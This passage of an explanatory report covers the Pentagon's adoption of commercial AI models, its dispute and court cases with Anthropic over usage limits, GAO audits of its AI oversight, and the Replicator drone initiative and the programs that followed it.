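Maven's first suppliers trained software for a particular military task. By 2025 the department could buy general-purpose models, also sold to the public, that can summarize a document or write code without special training. In July 2025, according to GAO, it signed other transaction agreements with four AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The four were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

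In December 2025, Michael said the approach had changed because consumers could not readily buy this kind of AI when the CDAO began, whereas four companies were now investing hundreds of billions of dollars. He said the CDAO would adapt their products and get them to users. That month the CDAO opened GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial models for sensitive but unclassified work. The first model was Gemini, from Google. Earlier that year, Google had dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, seven years after it left Maven.

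Michael said the site grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. When the site had 1 million users, the CDAO reported nearly 40 million prompts since the launch, or about 40 per user. That low average suggests that many users tried the tools only occasionally. Michael also said that a report to Congress that needed 200 hours of staff work could be done in five. That is his estimate for one kind of task, and it doesn't cover whether the reports were as good.

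### The dispute with Anthropic

Commercial models come with the seller's rules on how customers may use them. Anthropic's contract with the department prohibited some uses of its model, Claude, and from late 2025 the two sides negotiated over relaxing those limits. Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) reported in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* that the company objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance and in AI-powered weapons, citing how fast the models were advancing. Anthropic did not object to military work in general, and Claude was already running on classified systems.

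The Pentagon held that national security decisions belong to the government and that it should be able to use Claude as it saw fit. Officials also had a practical reason. If a model is part of a planning system, a supplier's rule could interfere with a legal operation. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy applied the principle generally, calling for models free of usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications.

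Anthropic refused to concede, and early in 2026 the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively kept the Pentagon's contractors from using Claude in their defense work. The department acted under two legal authorities, and the resulting cases went to different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She called the government's actions "unlawful retaliation" for the company's speech and permanently blocked them, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it.

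The government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no sign of hostility, and that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires.

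The request was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Entering December, Anthropic had a permanent order against one designation but had lost on the other.

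Meanwhile, the department was replacing Claude. In September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Agreements with several suppliers made the switch possible, but it still took months. It also leaves the department with fewer firms to choose from, and the remaining ones have seen what can happen to a firm that refuses. Some may accept the Pentagon's terms more readily. Others, especially the firms with little defense business that DIU was founded to attract, may decide that the work is not worth the risk to their business with other customers.

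### What GAO's auditors found

The department's own figures describe how widely its AI has spread, while GAO has examined whether the department can manage it, starting with the workforce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not say who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills, and so could not forecast how many people it would need. The department planned to label AI jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish defining the workforce by March 2027, but said it needed more money. GAO rates one of the report's three recommendations as partly addressed and the other two as open, with no update from the department as of September 2025. GAO's October 2026 audit still listed the workforce recommendations as unfinished in May 2026.

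A shortage of expertise matters when the department negotiates prices. GAO's April 2026 audit of AI purchases describes a proposal for AI targeting software on the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for licenses alone. The Army turned it down. Other buyers in the department may not hear about the offer, because Pentagon policy does not require officials to record what they learn from buying AI. GAO recommended such a requirement, and the department agreed.

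The October 2026 audit concerned Responsible AI, the department's term for making its systems safe, trustworthy and consistent with its ethical principles. The CDAO also leads this work, but its council for coordinating it across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials at four military organizations told the auditors that they had problems in those months that the council could have helped with. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete.

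GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and three did not know. Four had not identified the operational risks. Ten systems out of at least 378 cannot represent the whole department, and practice may have improved since the survey in the summer of 2025. However, the respondents included the Army, Navy and Air Force.

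The CDAO had authority to fill ten Responsible AI positions, including one for an ethicist. As of February 2026, it had filled three. Its officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring after its move under Michael.

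## Did Replicator show that the Pentagon can buy autonomous systems quickly and in quantity?

The CDAO could offer commercial AI models to a million people through a single website, but drones are harder to buy in quantity because they need factories, parts and trained crews. On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had ordered the CDAO's creation, told a defense industry conference that under an initiative called Replicator, the department would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems in multiple domains within 18 to 24 months. An attritable system is cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it in combat. "Multiple domains" meant that not all of the systems would be aircraft.

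Hicks wanted Replicator to help counter China, which had more ships, missiles and troops to send into a war in its own region. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), large numbers of cheap drones were supposed to spread American combat power out, giving an enemy more targets to hit and making it fire expensive missiles at inexpensive machines. Hicks also wanted to develop a way of buying that the department could reuse for other problems.

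### A process without an office

*Move Fast and Scale*, published in June 2026 by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, two people who ran Replicator, is the fullest account of how it worked. It covers the initiative's origins and first 17 months. Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter and proposed the name. In the biography printed with the article, Hicks (2026) also lists private-sector work as a board director and strategic adviser. Hicks and Sherman both have an interest in Replicator's reputation, so their account is more useful on how the process worked than on whether it succeeded.

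The military services nominated systems for Replicator that they were already developing or buying, and they managed the purchases themselves. Replicator was neither an office nor a new program. This arrangement was partly a concession to the Senate committee that writes the department's spending bill. In July 2023 the committee had objected to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start programs outside the yearly budget and preferred to leave purchasing to the services. Hicks also believed that earlier crash programs run from the secretary's office had delivered equipment without changing how the services bought it.

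Deciding what a command needs and which product meets that need can take one to two years when approvals happen one after another. Replicator's main innovation was to do as many of these steps as possible at the same time. Officials who would have passed a memo from office to office settled the matter on one secure call. Meanwhile, other staff worked out how many drones each factory could make, what they would cost, and which existing contracts the services could use. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her speech.

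DIU coordinated all this, and its director, Doug Beck, held a monthly meeting to remove obstacles. Harder problems went to a quarterly steering group that Hicks led with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A program office ordinarily needs the consent of testers, network-security officials, budget staff and others, any of whom can stop a purchase. The steering group brought these officials together under two people senior enough to demand answers from them.

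Secrecy slowed the process. DIU had always dealt in unclassified commercial technology and had no authority to classify information, so another Pentagon office had to write Replicator's secrecy rules, which took until spring 2024. The department also would not name suppliers until it had checked their defenses against hackers, which was awkward for young firms that wanted to show investors a Pentagon order.

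### Finding $500 million a year

In March 2024, Hicks put Replicator's cost at about $1 billion, split roughly equally between two years. The defense budget was then around $850 billion a year, so Replicator's share was about 0.06 percent. Hicks had told reporters the previous November it would be "about 0.5 percent," and the 2026 article repeats that figure. Half a percent would have been more than $4 billion a year. A misplaced decimal point may explain the discrepancy, since 0.05 percent is roughly right.

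Even this modest sum was hard to find. The department had sent Congress its fiscal 2024 budget request months before the speech, and the request did not include Replicator. Officials planned to draw on existing budget lines and to "reprogram" other money, which means moving it from one approved purpose to another. Congress must approve the move if the amount is large. Congress did not pass the fiscal 2024 budget until March 2024, six months late.

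The Congressional Research Service counts a $300 million reprogramming request from fiscal 2023 funds and $200 million in the fiscal 2024 budget. These add up to the planned $500 million, but they may overlap. Hicks and Sherman recall that Senate appropriators canceled the funds the department had offered to give up and put the money into the 2024 spending bill for Replicator, without waiting for four committees to debate the reprogramming request. Congress also published a total that was lower than the real one.

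Funding for the second year was even less certain. Congress extended the previous defense budget through all of fiscal 2025 instead of passing a regular one. The missing $500 million came in a separate spending law on July 4, 2025, less than eight weeks before Replicator's deadline, so it can't have paid for many of the drones that troops received by then.

### Hundreds by the deadline

The first systems reached troops in May 2024, nine months after the announcement, which was fast for the Pentagon. By November the department had considered more than 500 firms and made awards to more than 30, about three-quarters of them nontraditional defense contractors. More than 50 other firms were subcontractors.

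Large deliveries came more slowly. T.S. Allen, who had directed Replicator's drone effort at DIU, said in August 2025 that the unit had delivered "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left that summer and had put thousands more on contract. A week later, Sarah Pearson of DIU told reporters that the unit had fielded "hundreds, not multiple 1,000s," according to Aviation Today. She was discussing the Switchblade 600 model, so her figure may not cover every drone.

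The Congressional Research Service also reported that the department had fielded only hundreds, but it relied on one former official and did not make its own count. The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people involved and reached the same conclusion. The Pentagon keeps both the exact target and the number delivered secret, and some executives with Replicator contracts said even they did not know the target. The Pentagon also declined to give DefenseScoop details for *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger*. Replicator very probably missed its deadline, but nobody outside the department can say by how much, or whether later deliveries have brought the total into the thousands.

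Pearson nevertheless said, "We consider the problem set to have been met," and described Replicator as a prototype effort that DIU was now handing over. A prototype effort succeeds when a service agrees to take over the product, which is an easier standard to meet than Hicks's promise to deliver thousands of systems to troops.

The people The Washington Times interviewed disagreed about the cause. Some blamed ordinary purchasing rules. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned Congress in October 2023 that those rules could not work at that speed except in very limited circumstances. Others blamed DIU for favoring new firms whose products were still prototypes. One former official said the Trump administration had treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" because it came from the Biden administration, and another said the services bought fewer drones during the change of government,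 so DIU had to buy some itself. Fires and high winds in Southern California also interrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade. The late budget fits the timing as well as any of these explanations, and they could all have contributed.

Officials have said little about technical failures. Pearson said that "you learn through failure" with autonomous systems, that it was better for them to collide with one another than for a person to be hurt, and that testing had led to fixes. The Congressional Research Service raised doubts about whether the chosen drones could fly far enough for a war in the Pacific or cope with the weather there. The department's inspector general began looking into those matters in July 2024.

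### Was the process the real achievement?

Replicator's defenders, including Hicks, Sherman and former DIU leaders, say its main purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys, and that the number of drones mattered less. Their best evidence is that the first delivery came nine months after the announcement, and that Congress agreed to fund something the department had not budgeted for. They can also cite Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific and was the main customer. He said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were training with it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides" toward its goal.

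Most of these people have a stake in how Replicator is judged. Allen and Beck ran the program, and Christian Brose, who publicly told its critics to be quiet in 2023, was president of Anduril, one of its suppliers. The critics have interests too, since they include established contractors who complained, several of them anonymously, that DIU preferred Silicon Valley. Paparo has less at stake, but a commander who has asked for drones is unlikely to criticize them in public.

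The department tried to repeat the process with Replicator 2, which Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered in September 2024 to buy defenses against small drones for bases and troop concentrations. Hicks and Grady ran a similar selection, with the services more involved from the start. The department announced the first purchase on January 11, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). This was more than 15 months after Austin's order, whereas the first Replicator had delivered drones in nine months. The comparison is rough because a change of administration and a reorganization came in between, but it doesn't suggest that the process had become routine.

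The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a September 2025 study based on interviews in Congress, the department and industry, found early promise but left open whether the process was sustainable. By November the steering group appeared to have fallen out of use. Much of Replicator's speed had come from the attention of two senior officials, and their successors had other plans. Replicator had no office of its own, which helped it start quickly without new legislation but left it with no permanent home or steady funding. Defense One (2026) blamed that weakness for Replicator's trouble in 2025.

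### How commercial were the drones?

DIU was created to bring commercial technology into the military, but Replicator's best-known purchase, the Switchblade 600, was designed as a weapon by AeroVironment, an established maker of military drones. It is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Ukraine had already used it widely. In 2024 the Army said it planned to buy more than 1,000 over the next year under Replicator, a larger order for an existing military product.

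Other drones came from newer firms. Anduril supplied the Altius-600, another loitering munition, and the Ghost-X, a small helicopter-like aircraft. Performance Drone Works supplied the C-100 quadcopter. Private investors have paid for much of such firms' growth, and some of the firms design their products for ordinary assembly lines. But the military is their intended customer, so they bring commercial money and methods more than commercial products. The C-100 is the closest to spin-on, because the civilian market made quadcopters cheap and common.

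The Pentagon could not simply buy civilian quadcopters, because a Chinese company, DJI, dominated the market for small drones and many of their parts. Carter and Perry had assumed in 1990 that commercial suppliers would be safe for the Pentagon to use. For drones, the department had to help create an American industry by promising to be its customer, which is closer to what it did for microchips in 1960 than to buying existing products from Silicon Valley.

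Commercial AI might have contributed most in software. The second group of Replicator purchases focused on communications and on programs that let different drones work together, and seven companies received software awards. Their usual customers have little need to coordinate aircraft and boats while an enemy jams the signals, so much of this work was also specific to the military. The public record doesn't show how well the software performed.

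The term "nontraditional" can also make the suppliers sound newer to defense than they were. According to The Washington Times's sources, small and medium-sized businesses did about two-thirds of DIU's work, including Replicator, and only about a third of those firms, or roughly a fifth of the total, were new to defense. The department's three-quarters figure is based on the legal definition of the term, so many of those firms may have sold to the military before.

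### What Replicator left behind

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is Replicator's direct successor. The Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times (2025) that the whole portfolio had moved from DIU to this new group under Special Operations Command. The Pentagon denied that Replicator was a model for Hegseth's wider purchasing reforms, calling it "one of many case studies" in bypassing the normal system. That denial warrants some caution because the administration had little reason to credit its predecessor.

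Congress gave DAWG about $226 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, but a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of this covers all the department's work on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance. The request is therefore not comparable to Replicator's planned two-year cost, though it is more than 50 times as large. Officials put the $53.6 billion in a separate spending bill, which gives them more flexibility over when to spend it, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains. By September the bill looked unlikely to pass. Without it, DAWG would have about $1 billion.

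DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, said then that its momentum would fade if it didn't get "something," according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). He also described a problem that buying quickly from many firms can create. A Special Forces unit in Alabama was using six to eight drone systems that each required different skills, and it wanted the department to settle on one or two.

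Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's defense against drones, is only partly a continuation of Replicator 2. Hegseth created it in August 2025 and gave it Replicator 2's resources. But his memo, reproduced in Small Wars Journal, also closed an existing counter-drone office under the Army, and the task force took over the wider counter-drone work.

The Drone Dominance Program resembles Replicator but has a separate origin. West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, told the Senate that it grew out of a presidential order and a Hegseth memo in mid-2025. The plan was to spend $1.1 billion on more than 200,000 small attack drones by January 2028, or about $5,500 each. Soldiers test competing drones in events called Gauntlets, and the department orders from the companies whose drones perform best. Hicks and Sherman believe Replicator laid the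 foundation for such programs. It may have encouraged manufacturers to expand, but the Pentagon had seen what cheap drones could do on a much larger scale in Ukraine.

The first Gauntlet led to orders for about 30,000 drones. After the second, in September 2026, the department planned to buy about 60,000 more, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). All 11 models in the second Gauntlet's long-distance test flew 15 kilometers, while only 24 percent of drones in the first flew 10. The drone quantities are far larger than Replicator's, but a drone with a range of 15 kilometers cannot replace one that must cross long stretches of the Pacific.

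By August, parts shortages were also slowing deliveries of drones ordered from the first winners, Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. West and Metz had warned in February that demand might strain American parts makers. The program was meanwhile preparing to exclude motors and batteries from China and certain other countries, which should eventually strengthen American suppliers but makes parts harder to find now.

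On June 29, 2026, nearly three years after Hicks's speech, Hegseth acknowledged in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) that the country had been "slow to field these capabilities at scale." For Replicator, Hicks had relied on the services' cooperation, but Hegseth put DAWG and the counter-drone task force under a single manager who can give the services orders. The manager has authority over budgets, technical standards and purchases, including much of what the services buy.

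In November the department announced that this manager's organization had delivered more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East during the year, for about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of these were defenses against drones, and that the rest included just over 1,300 attack drones and about 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. The kinds of weapons that the first Replicator was meant to supply therefore made up only about 6 percent of the total.

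The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026, is further removed from Replicator. It is supposed to connect drone buying with combat use so that troops and engineers can change designs quickly, a lesson Hegseth attributed to Ukraine. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the department needs legislation to establish the command and hopes to do so by October 1, 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test the idea. Its co-leader, Owen West of DIU, also runs the unmanned-systems portfolio that now contains DAWG. The command may therefore inherit what remains of Replicator, though Hegseth did not present it as a continuation.
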